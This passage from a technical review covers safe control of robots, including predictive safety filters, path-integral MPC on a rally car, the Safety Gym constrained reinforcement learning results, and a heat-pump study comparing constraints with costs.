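| CBF filter with learned correction | Yes, with wrong parameters | Filter on each action | Low after little data |
| PPO with safety layer | No | Learned filter on each action | Similar in the end, after much more data |
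| PPO | No | None | Fall during training, but stay higher than for GP-MPC and the CBF filter |

PPO and SAC needed roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the tracking accuracy that GP-MPC had before any learning. GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. After training, both reinforcement learning methods balanced the pole about as well as GP-MPC, and PPO also caught up on the quadrotor. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference in data largely to the model that GP-MPC received at the start, so their result mostly reflects the value of prior knowledge. A robot whose physics nobody can write down would not have this advantage.

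In another test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside its constraints, so no controller could both follow the path exactly and meet the constraints. GP-MPC met the constraints by tracking the path less accurately, while an MPC with the uncorrected model violated them. PPO with the safety layer had difficulty balancing the two demands. These results suggest that including constraints in the plan matters most when the task conflicts with them, provided that the model is good enough. Yuan and colleagues report violations as curves, without a table of counts, and all the tests were in simulation.

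### Predictive safety filters

The MPC controllers in that comparison chose the robot's actions themselves. A predictive safety filter leaves the choice to another policy and uses MPC only to check it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed such a filter for reinforcement learning. When the learner proposes an action u_L, the filter solves

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

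subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X, uᵢ ∈ U for i = 0, …, N − 1, and x_N ∈ S,

where x₀ is the measured state and S is a terminal safe set. Only the first action appears in the cost. The remaining actions form a backup plan, whose sole purpose is to show that the robot could still reach S. If some backup plan begins with the learner's action, the filter lets that action through unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that has one.

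Their version allows a more general terminal set, so the full problem can become unsolvable even with a perfect model. The filter then solves the problem with a horizon one step shorter, for which the rest of the last backup plan is always a solution. If the full problem stays unsolvable, the horizon keeps shrinking until the robot reaches S, where the simple controller takes over.

For an uncertain model, the filter tightens the limits on later steps of the plan. The fraction taken off at step i is

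εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ).

The number ε sets the allowance for the first step, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could remove an error. With the values used in the experiment, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits shrink by 2% at the first step, 20% at the tenth and 38% at the twentieth.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the robot then satisfies all its constraints at all times with at least a chosen probability. This is the whole-run probability that Mestres and colleagues prefer. The proof requires a terminal safe set, an initial optimisation problem that has a solution, dynamics that feedback can stabilise around any planned path, and a reliable estimate of the model error that doesn't change abruptly between neighbouring states. The model error must also be below a threshold that depends on the chosen ε. The theorem shows that this threshold exists but doesn't give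 its value, and in the experiment the team set the constraint tightening using trial simulations.

In that experiment, a learner had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. The terminal set contained the states within 30° of hanging down and moving at less than 30° per second. For every new action, the filter had to find a way to bring the pendulum back to this set within 20 steps, or about one second. After eight attempts and 30 seconds of data, the pendulum reached the top without a violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learner broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

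Three years later, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They added a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and leads the robot back to states where the original filter works, though the robot may violate its constraints on the way. Numerical examples support the method.

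### A rally car that treats the track edge as a cost

Path integral control is a form of MPC that can put the safety requirement entirely into the cost function. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used it in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* to drive AutoRally, a 22 kg, one-fifth-scale electric car, around a dirt track at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Forty times a second, the car's computer took its previous plan, added random changes to the steering and throttle, and simulated where each altered plan would lead over the next two seconds. Plan k, with random changes εₖ, received a total cost Sₖ and the weight

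wₖ = exp(−(Sₖ − S_min)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−(Sⱼ − S_min)/λ),

where S_min is the lowest cost among the samples. The new plan was the old one plus the weighted average Σ wₖεₖ, with some smoothing. The constant λ, here 12.5, sets how strongly the average favours cheap plans. A plan that costs 10 more than the best one has 45% of its weight.

The cost had terms for speed, sideways sliding and position on the track. The position term at step t was

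h + 0.9ᵗ · 10,000 · [h > 0.99],

where h rises from 0 in the middle of the track to 1 at its edge, and the bracket is 1 outside the boundary and 0 inside. A plan that leaves the track immediately costs about 10,000 more than one that stays on it. Its relative weight is e⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is zero for any practical purpose.

The factor 0.9ᵗ greatly reduces the penalty for leaving the track later in the plan. After 80 steps, at the end of the two seconds, one step off the track adds only 2.2 to the cost, and the plan keeps 84% of its weight in the average (if the position term as a whole has a weight of 1). The full penalty worked at every step in simulation with a perfect model, but Williams and colleagues needed the discount on the real car. On the dirt track, a bump could push almost all the sampled plans off the track, leaving too few samples for a stable average.

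The formula depends only on differences in cost, so if every sampled plan leaves the track, the lowest-cost plan still gets the largest weight and the car still receives a command. Williams and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a car already touching a barrier has to steer away from it. The drawback is that the controller issues a command in the same way whether or not a safe plan exists.

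The method also had no terminal safe set. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) describes the car's implementation as using only a running cost, with no terminal cost. The long horizon probably made up for some of this, because a car that can brake at 4.5 m/s² stops from 9 m/s within two seconds.

### Seventeen hundred laps

The experiment compared path integral control with the cross-entropy method, which averages the best 20% of sampled plans with equal weights. Both methods used the same cost, and each ran with two dynamics models fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. One model was a small neural network and the other was a formula based on the physics of a car. The team aimed for 100 laps in each direction at each of three target speeds. It completed 17 of the 24 combinations of method, model, direction and speed, for a total of more than 1,700 laps, and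 stopped the other seven because the car drove too recklessly or unstably.

The table gives the percentage of successful laps, counter-clockwise first and clockwise second.

| Target speed | Path integral, neural network | Path integral, physics formula | Cross-entropy, neural network | Cross-entropy, physics formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 83 / 97 |
| 8.5 m/s | 100 / 100 | 89 / 89 | 91 / 85 | under 50 / under 50 |
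| 11 m/s | 100 / 76 | under 50 / under 50 | 66 / under 50 | not completed |

With the neural network, path integral control failed only in the clockwise runs at the highest speed. In those runs, the network predicted sharper turns than the car made, so the car ran wide in the corners and left the track. The penalty for leaving the track was as large as before, but it did not prevent this because the simulated plans stayed on the track. A hard constraint on the same predictions would have had the same problem. Williams and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the error, because the human driver handled the car slightly differently in each direction.

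Cross-entropy failed for another reason. It weights the best 20% of plans equally, so any of them that leave the track count as much as the others, whatever their penalty. The car repeatedly crossed the boundary even in the counter-clockwise direction, where the network was accurate. The same cost function was safer with the other optimiser, so one can tell little about safety from a penalty of 10,000 without knowing how the optimiser uses it.

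A car that scores 100% over 100 independent laps could still have a true failure rate of about 3% per lap. The team also excluded laps that failed for reasons outside the controller, such as a lost GPS signal, although a car on a public road would have to handle such failures too.

Later versions tried to make the method more robust. One of them, Tube-MPPI, follows a nominal path, as in tube MPC. *Robust Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2021) shows that Tube-MPPI can fail when the real car starts to slide off the track while the nominal car continues straight ahead, and the plan for the real car does not recover. The paper's remedy is to include the corrective feedback in the simulated plans. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) adds a control barrier function to the sampling method, which moves part of the safety requirement back from the cost towards a constraint. On a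 real AutoRally car with disturbances that its model did not include, this method drove 11% faster with 20 sampled plans than the standard method did with 10,000, and the team observed no collisions.

### Learning the safe region from data

For the rally car, the team surveyed the track boundary with GPS and wrote the penalty by hand. A robot can also learn what to avoid. Brunke and colleagues describe planners in which several neural networks estimate the probability of a collision from the current state and a planned sequence of actions. MPC then favours plans with a low estimate, so the estimate acts as a learned safety cost that encourages safety but does not guarantee it.

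Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, instead learn the components of a predictive safety filter. Five neural networks first learn the dynamics from 8,000 steps recorded with a safe but clumsy controller, which is less than three minutes of data at 50 steps per second. Each network then predicts its own tube for every action the learner proposes, and the filter accepts the action only if all five tubes satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal set.

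The terminal set also comes from data. At first it covers only the starting states. During training, the method collects all the states from which the filter has found a safe plan and takes their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The terminal set grows to an earlier version of this hull, so that the learner cannot immediately exploit errors in the networks. The hull also includes states between the recorded ones, which the robot may never have visited. Treating them as safe is justified only if the true safe set is convex, as the method assumes.

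In simulations of a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, the filter led to far fewer violations than most of the reinforcement learning methods compared, although one did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physics model, with parameters wrong by 20%, cut violations by roughly another factor of ten.

The safety argument follows the earlier proof of recursive feasibility, with the last successful plan as the fallback. It assumes that the five networks together capture the real motion. Gronauer and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, because networks are accurate only where they have data. The optimiser failed to find a plan in up to 2% of steps on most tasks, and in up to 39% on the two-joint arm. After N failures in a row, the filter turns its hard constraints into soft ones with high penalties. On the arm, the method may therefore have relied on a cost much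 more often than readers would expect from the word "certification".

### Recent work and the nominal prediction

Terminal sets and terminal costs are hard to construct for nonlinear systems with random disturbances. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, Li and Lee (2026) learn the terminal cost from simulated runs. This cost is μ + κσ, where μ is the predicted cost after the end of the plan and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. A positive κ makes the controller avoid final states about which it has little data.

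The learned cost reflects the average effect of disturbances because the simulated runs include them. The plan does not, and the hard constraints apply only to this nominal plan, up to its horizon. A disturbance can therefore push the real state over a limit that every predicted state respects, and the controller has no tube to absorb it. In the tests, the states stayed well within their limits, and the tracking error was 81% lower on average than with the same MPC without the learned cost. This is good evidence that the controller performs better, but it comes from a simulated chemical reactor, and no proof guarantees the margins observed in those runs.

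Dawood's *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators* used MPC filters to train groups of robots without collisions, and the resulting policies worked on physical robots. Fixed filters often made the robots too cautious, which slowed learning, so a second learned policy adjusted the constraint settings during operation and reduced the number of times the optimiser failed. In the last stage, a learned component replaces the optimiser. It predicts the safety cost of an action and corrects the action when the risk is high, which saves the time of solving an optimisation problem at every step. Dawood tested the MPC-based methods on physical robots but this component only in simulation. Without the optimiser there is no backup plan, so the proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies, and safety depends on how well the learned cost predicts danger.

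## Learning from a safety cost: the Safety Gym experiments

A robot without a dynamics model cannot calculate its braking distance or plan a way back to safety, but it can record how often something goes wrong and learn to make that happen less. Safe reinforcement learning builds on such records. Each training step yields a reward r and a safety cost c.

### A budget for collisions

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines the two numbers into one optimisation problem. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, developed the theory for a controller that minimises one cost while inequalities limit several others. In reinforcement learning, the task is to find the policy that maximises

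E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over many episodes, γ is the discount factor and d is the budget. A designer can limit collisions and speeding separately by giving each its own cost and budget.

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a room. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but always causes one collision, while the slow route earns 6 and causes none. With a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode and no discounting, the best policy takes the fast route in every tenth episode. It earns 6.4 on average and meets the budget exactly. At 50 deliveries a day, the robot would have five collisions.

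A policy that never collides would earn less reward and so would not be optimal, which means the collisions don't come from poor training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) argue in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that this is a problem with CMDPs in general, because an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with overly cautious behaviour the rest of the time.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for setting a budget for safety costs rather than a penalty, because engineers already specify acceptable accident rates, while nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety. They also expect safety costs to carry over between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Critics reply that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward.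 Ray and colleagues accept that the cost still has to be specified, and suggest learning it from human judgements where it is hard to write down.

### A price that adjusts itself

For a small problem with known dynamics, linear programming can find the optimal policy. Neural network policies need an iterative method, and the most common one uses a Lagrange multiplier λ as the price of a unit of safety cost. Write J for the policy's expected total reward and J_C for its expected total safety cost. The training loop has three steps:

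1. Run the current policy for some episodes and estimate J and J_C.
2. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)).
3. Adjust the policy to increase J − λJ_C, and repeat.

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds its safety limit and falls when the policy is below it, at a rate set by the constant K. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. The designer sets the acceptable collision rate instead of the fine, and the Lagrangian method raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

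For the parcel robot, the right penalty is 4, at which both routes are worth 6. Adding back the penalty times the budget, 4 × 0.1, gives 6.4, the constrained optimum. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the penalized and constrained problems agree in this way under suitable conditions.

Finding the right λ is harder than this suggests. Suppose λ starts at 0, K = 0.5, and the robot switches completely to whichever route is worth more. It takes the fast route for nine iterations while λ rises by 0.45 each time, to 4.05. Then it switches to the slow route, and λ falls by 0.05 per iteration until it drops below 4 and the fast route is worth more again. From then on, the robot takes the fast route in one iteration out of ten. Averaged over training, it meets the budget of 0.1, but each individual policy either always collides or never does, and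 the latest policy when training stops could be either kind. Neural network policies change more gradually, but the same kind of cycle appears in their training.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy produced during training to stay close to the budget. Their method, CPO, searches only a trust region, which contains the policies whose action probabilities differ little from those of the current policy πₖ. Within it, CPO looks for the policy that maximises

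E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward expected from taking action a in state s instead of following πₖ there, and A_C is the same quantity for the safety cost. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, and δ is its upper limit.

The left side of the cost constraint predicts the new policy's total cost, using the states that the old policy visited. The new policy will visit slightly different ones, so the prediction contains an error. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on it:

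J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected change in cost, in either direction, that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state.

This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the policy to exceed its budget by 140. But if no time step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so any policy satisfies the bound at these values. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps to the budget if the first policy does, but its steps would be too small for practical use.

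The practical algorithm departs further from the theory. Solving the problem exactly takes too much computation for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. It estimates all of them from a limited number of episodes. The theorem assumes an exact solution and exact expectations, so it no longer applies. A linear approximation misses any curvature in the cost, and the sample average can be 24 when the true average is 30. CPO checks each proposed step before accepting it, but with the same samples. When a policy is so far over the budget that no step in the trust region would meet it, CPO takes a step to reduce the cost alone, regardless of the reward.

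To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin. A learned model predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and CPO counted this probability as an additional cost. Their simulated robots had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit on every task, while the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. A four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. With a fixed penalty, the same robot incurred very high costs at a weight of 1 and never learned the task at a weight of 5.

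### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a larger simulated test, and got the opposite result. Achiam co-wrote both papers.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs, each with three controls. Their tasks are to move to a series of goal positions, press buttons in a prescribed order, or push a box to a target. The hazards are circular danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task comes in two levels of clutter, making 18 environments. Another nine have no hazards and are used to check that a robot can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe path.

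An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the safety cost. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps. They trained agents with five algorithms. Two of these, PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), were unconstrained and received no information about the safety cost. The other three were CPO, which builds on TRPO, and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO.

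The table gives averages over the 18 environments as fractions of the result for unconstrained PPO. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the budget, and "cost during training" counts every unsafe step throughout training.

| Learner | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training | Return on Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
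| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The Lagrangian learners nearly met the budget but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but well over half of the excess cost remained. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to meet the budget to approximation errors, and infer that their environments are harder than those used to test CPO in 2017. Their version of CPO also left out the learned predictor that the 2017 version had used as a safety margin. They tuned all the methods by hand and ran each only three times per environment, so I would not read much into the difference between the two Lagrangian learners.

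A low safety cost can mean little by itself, as the Doggo results show. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk and reach its targets. The Lagrangian version came close to meeting the budget but had a return of zero, much like the cart that never moves. Lagrangian TRPO did much better with Point, the simplest robot. It kept 57% of PPO's return and exceeded the budget by only 1.4% as much as PPO did.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

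*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the cycles with control theory. The multiplier adds up all past excess cost, which makes its update an integral controller, and such controllers tend to overshoot. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks when the cost has fallen to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost far below the limit. This makes the multiplier fall, and it reaches its lowest point as the cost rises past the limit again.

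Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard industrial PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)).

I is the accumulated excess, never allowed below zero, and J_C,prev is the cost at the previous iteration. Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost falls from 65 to 45 to 25 over three iterations. With K_I = 0.01 alone, λ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and stays there, so the penalty is at its highest when the policy no longer exceeds the budget. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.02 changes the sequence to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, so the penalty starts high and decreases as the cost approaches the budget. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even while the policy is within its budget.

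On a button task with Doggo, the ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated at cost limits from 50 to 200, and adding the proportional term damped the oscillations. In four environments covering all three robots, the proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training over a wide range of K_I. A very large K_I also stopped the oscillations, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term could also prevent the first overshoot. These changes made training follow the cost limit more closely, but some of the limits were high, such as 200, which lets Doggo spend a fifth of every episode in unsafe contact.

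The delay in the multiplier is still a research problem. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction to it, so that the effective price becomes

λ + α · max(0, g)/‖∇g‖²,

where g is the excess over the budget, α sets the strength of the correction, and ∇g describes how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters. Like the proportional term, this correction acts as soon as the policy exceeds its budget and disappears when it is back within it. The division makes the correction gentle where a small change in the parameters would lower the cost a lot, and strong where the cost hardly responds. The correction leaves the candidate solutions of the original problem unchanged, as Belouadah and colleagues prove. On navigation and locomotion tasks, their policies returned to the budget sooner and earned more reward within it than policies trained with earlier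 Lagrangian and penalty methods.

### Unsafe steps during training

Even with a perfectly steady multiplier, there would still be many accidents. The Point and Car robots trained in Safety Gym for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A learner that exactly met the budget of 25 unsafe steps in every episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps during training. Doggo trained ten times as long, so the same budget would allow 2.5 million.

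Ray and colleagues consider this a basic limit of learners that have neither a dynamics model nor a memory of past experience to train on. Such a learner must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. They therefore propose judging methods by the average cost over all of training as well as by the final policy. The Lagrangian learners' average cost over training was about a quarter of that of unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues admit that a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same average cost as a steady one.

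Researchers usually train in simulation so that collisions damage nothing. All the experiments in this section were simulated, and researchers have since used simulation to train vision-language-action models on safety costs. But Ray and colleagues expect simulators to be inadequate for robots that interact with people, because human behaviour is hard to simulate, and so they expect more training to take place in the real world. Meeting the cost budget in a simulator also doesn't show that a policy will meet it on a physical robot. The simulator computes the safety cost without error because it tracks the position of every vase, while a physical robot would need sensors to detect that it had knocked one over.

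### Limits on single states and on bad episodes

Other constraints can replace the one on expected total cost. Ray and colleagues describe a state-wise version that requires E[c(s, a)] ≤ d in every state s, averaging only over the actions the policy might choose there. Caution in one episode then can no longer offset a collision in another. The safety layer that Yuan and colleagues added to PPO was a filter of this sort. But a condition on the next step alone comes too late for a robot with momentum, such as the cart 0.3 m from the wall. To act in time, the cost would have to flag every state outside the safe set, and the boundary of that set is unknown to a learner without a model.

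Tail-risk measures are also based on the total cost of an episode, but they treat the bad episodes separately. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total exceeds some level. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst 10%. If the parcel robot collides once in every tenth episode, it averages 0.1 collisions per episode overall but 1 in the worst 10%. Limiting the second figure to 0.1 would allow a collision in only one episode out of 100. *TRC* (2023) combines conditional value at risk with a trust-region method similar to CPO. Collisions are far less frequent under such limits but remain possible.

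### Safety-Gymnasium and results from 2026

Safety Gym depended on a software interface whose developers stopped updating it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium*. They added a racing car and an "ant" robot, speed limits, tasks for several robots at once, camera-only input and a pair of robotic hands. They also provided code for 16 algorithms and compared them in 54 environments. The customary budget is still 25.

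Moghimi and Ávila Pires used this benchmark to test a constraint on the excess. If C is the total cost of an episode and b the budget, they require

E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0,

with a small tolerance in practice. Take one episode with a cost of 10 and another with a cost of 40. Their mean is 25, so together they satisfy an ordinary budget of 25. Their average excess is 7.5, which violates the new constraint.

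The policy, called UCP, also receives the running total of its cost as an input, so it can act more cautiously when little of the budget is left. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, so a user can change the budget later without retraining.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared UCP with variants of itself on the task in which Car drives to goals among hazards, at the lower level of clutter. Each row of the table covers five trained policies with 1,000 episodes each, at a budget of 25.

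| Constraint and training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, random budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess, budget fixed at 25 | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Mean cost, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Mean cost, fixed budget, no running total | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

By the benchmark's usual criteria, the policy in the last row is the best, with the highest return and a mean cost within the budget. But it exceeds the budget in 29% of episodes, and its cost in those episodes averages almost twice the limit. UCP's return is about 9% lower, but it exceeds the budget only a third as often. Among the earlier methods that Moghimi and Ávila Pires found to meet the budget on this task, the best returns were 29.1 with a learned dynamics model and 22.1 without one, both lower than UCP's.

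UCP also outperformed the other methods on all 16 navigation tasks. Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical analysis as its main limitation. Its constraint also does not penalize costs below the budget.

The second method, MC-UCP, gives each kind of hazard its own budget and multiplier. In the more cluttered version of the driving task, with separate budgets of 15 for entering danger zones, touching vases and setting vases in motion, MC-UCP achieved a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, compared with a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2 for UCP. With all three budgets set to zero, MC-UCP still incurred an average cost of 4.3, and its return was slightly below zero.

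## One limit posed as a constraint and as a cost: a heat pump experiment

A Lagrangian learner is given a constraint but trains on a weighted sum of reward and safety cost, much as it would if a designer had chosen a penalty by hand. So a constraint and a cost can sometimes produce the same controller, and for MPC, optimisation theory gives the conditions under which they do.

### Slack variables and exact penalties

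A slack variable s measures how far a solution goes over a limit. Instead of g(x) ≤ 0, the optimiser has to satisfy

g(x) ≤ s, s ≥ 0,

and pays a penalty for s on top of the task cost. The cruise control program softened its speed target in this way. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) does the same with the edge of a race track.

Suppose a robot has the task cost (v − 3)², so it would ideally drive at 3 m/s, but the speed limit is 2 m/s. With a hard constraint it drives at 2 m/s. With a linear penalty it minimises

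(v − 3)² + w · max(0, v − 2).

At w = 1 the robot drives at 2.5 m/s. At w = 2 it drives at 2 m/s, and every larger weight gives the same result. The threshold of 2 is the Lagrange multiplier of the speed limit, the rate at which the task cost would fall if the limit were raised slightly. With a quadratic penalty, w · max(0, v − 2)², the robot always exceeds the limit. Its speed is 2 + 1/(1 + w), which is still 2.01 m/s at w = 100, because squaring makes the penalty for a tiny violation very small.

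Control engineers call the linear penalty exact. Wu and Braatz (2024) state both results for MPC and cite *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) for the linear one. For the penalty to be exact, the weight must generally exceed the largest multiplier of the softened constraints, and the hard-constrained problem must have a solution, as *BP-MPC* (2023) specifies. If the hard-constrained problem has no solution, the plan approaches the one that violates the constraints least as the weight grows.

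The threshold depends on the situation. If the same robot would ideally drive at 5 m/s, the multiplier rises to 6, and a weight of 3, which was enough before, now lets it drive at 3.5 m/s. An MPC controller solves a new problem at every step, so its weight has to exceed the largest multiplier over all the states it may encounter. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) gives this condition and notes that it is hard to evaluate, partly because engineers often have no explicit description of those states. Choosing a very large weight to be safe can cause numerical problems. When the hard problem has no solution, the size of the weight affects how well the solver performs, according to *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024).

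Limits on actions are normally hard constraints, since a motor cannot exceed its maximum torque. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that softening a collision constraint changes which solutions are feasible, so the optimiser may accept a plan that includes a collision.

### A simulated house in Brussels

Most comparisons of MPC with reinforcement learning use one formulation for each method, so a difference in results could come from either the method or the formulation. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by posing the same temperature limits as constraints and as costs in both methods.

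The experiment used a detailed simulation of a 192 m² house in Brussels with a family of five. A 15 kW heat pump warms the floor, and there is no cooling. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets the compressor to a level between 0 and 1. The task cost is the electricity used. The temperature should stay within a band around 22.5 °C that extends 0.5 to 3 degrees on each side while the family is at home and 3 to 10 degrees otherwise. One degree outside the band for one hour counts as one kelvin-hour of violation.

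In the soft formulation, the controller minimises energy use plus a weight w times the violation. The team tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2 with MPC and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. At w = 2, each kelvin-hour of violation counts as much as 8 kWh of electricity for the whole house. For the hard formulation, the team used MPC with an exact penalty, and Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG with a violation budget of zero.

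The table gives averages over three 14-day test periods outside the summer. The figures for the learners are also averages over five training runs.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard thermostat-style controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Soft MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Soft SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Soft DDPG, w = 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Hard MPC | 2.30 | 4.3 |
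| Hard SAC (Lagrangian) | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| Hard DDPG (Lagrangian) | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Hard MPC used 6.8% more energy than soft MPC at the largest weight, and its violations were a third lower. With SAC, the hard formulation used 33% more energy and reduced violations by 43%. With DDPG, it used 30% more energy and reduced violations by 11%. The standard deviation of the learners' violations across training runs was nearly half the mean, so the 11% reduction could easily be due to chance.

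### What "hard" meant in the experiment

No hard controller could keep the temperature within the band throughout, because a test period can begin with the house outside the band, and without cooling the controller cannot lower a temperature that is too high. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore implemented the hard formulation as a very large weight. In MPC they used 1,000, but the exact value mattered little, since energy use changed by only 0.7% between weights of 100 and 1,000.

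For the learners, the size of the weight mattered much more. Some violation was unavoidable and the budget was zero, so the Lagrange multiplier could only rise. In every run it reached its cap of 100, which was fifty times the largest weight in the soft experiments. Ordinary DDPG trained with a fixed weight of 100 used only 2.5% more energy than the Lagrangian version, which is within the variation between runs. Ordinary SAC at that weight used about 10% more than its Lagrangian version. The extra 30% or so therefore depends on the cap the team chose, and would probably have been different with another cap.

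At w = 2, the energy use of the three algorithms differed by at most 2%, and Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight matter more than the algorithm. However, the 2% figure covers only energy use at that weight. The soft learners violated the limits about twice as much as soft MPC, and the hard learners violated them more than hard MPC while using at least 20% more energy. MPC had the advantage of forecasts of the heat given off by the family and its appliances, which the learners did not receive.

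The choice of weight had the greatest effect on energy use between about 0.05 and 0.4. At the lowest weights, the policy that minimized the cost function was not to heat at all, which led to 2,390 kelvin-hours of violation. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 increased MPC's energy use by only 3% and cut its violations by more than half. Avoiding one kelvin-hour of violation took at most 0.003 kWh/m² at weights between 0.05 and 0.4, but 0.069 kWh/m² when moving from soft MPC at w = 2 to hard MPC, and 0.39 kWh/m² for DDPG.

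The experiment simulated one building in one climate, and slow decisions and errors matter much less in a building than in a robot. A building's temperature changes over hours, so MPC could take about four seconds for each decision. Letting a house get a degree too cold is also reversible, unlike a robot collision.

### The closest robot studies

No robot study seems to have posed the same limit as both a constraint and a cost in both MPC and reinforcement learning. The nearest comparison on a physical robot is *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), in which Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues taught a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up. They replaced the reward with five kinds of constraint, including the final pose, no contact between body and floor, and a maximum leg speed of 2 radians per second. In simulation, the resulting policy reached the upright pose, while policies trained with five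 hand-designed rewards did not. The constrained policy also worked on the real robot without further training.

However, the hand-designed rewards covered only pose and falling, so they did not express the same limits. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could have worked. Their result is better evidence that rewards are hard to design than that constraints and costs lead to different behaviour.

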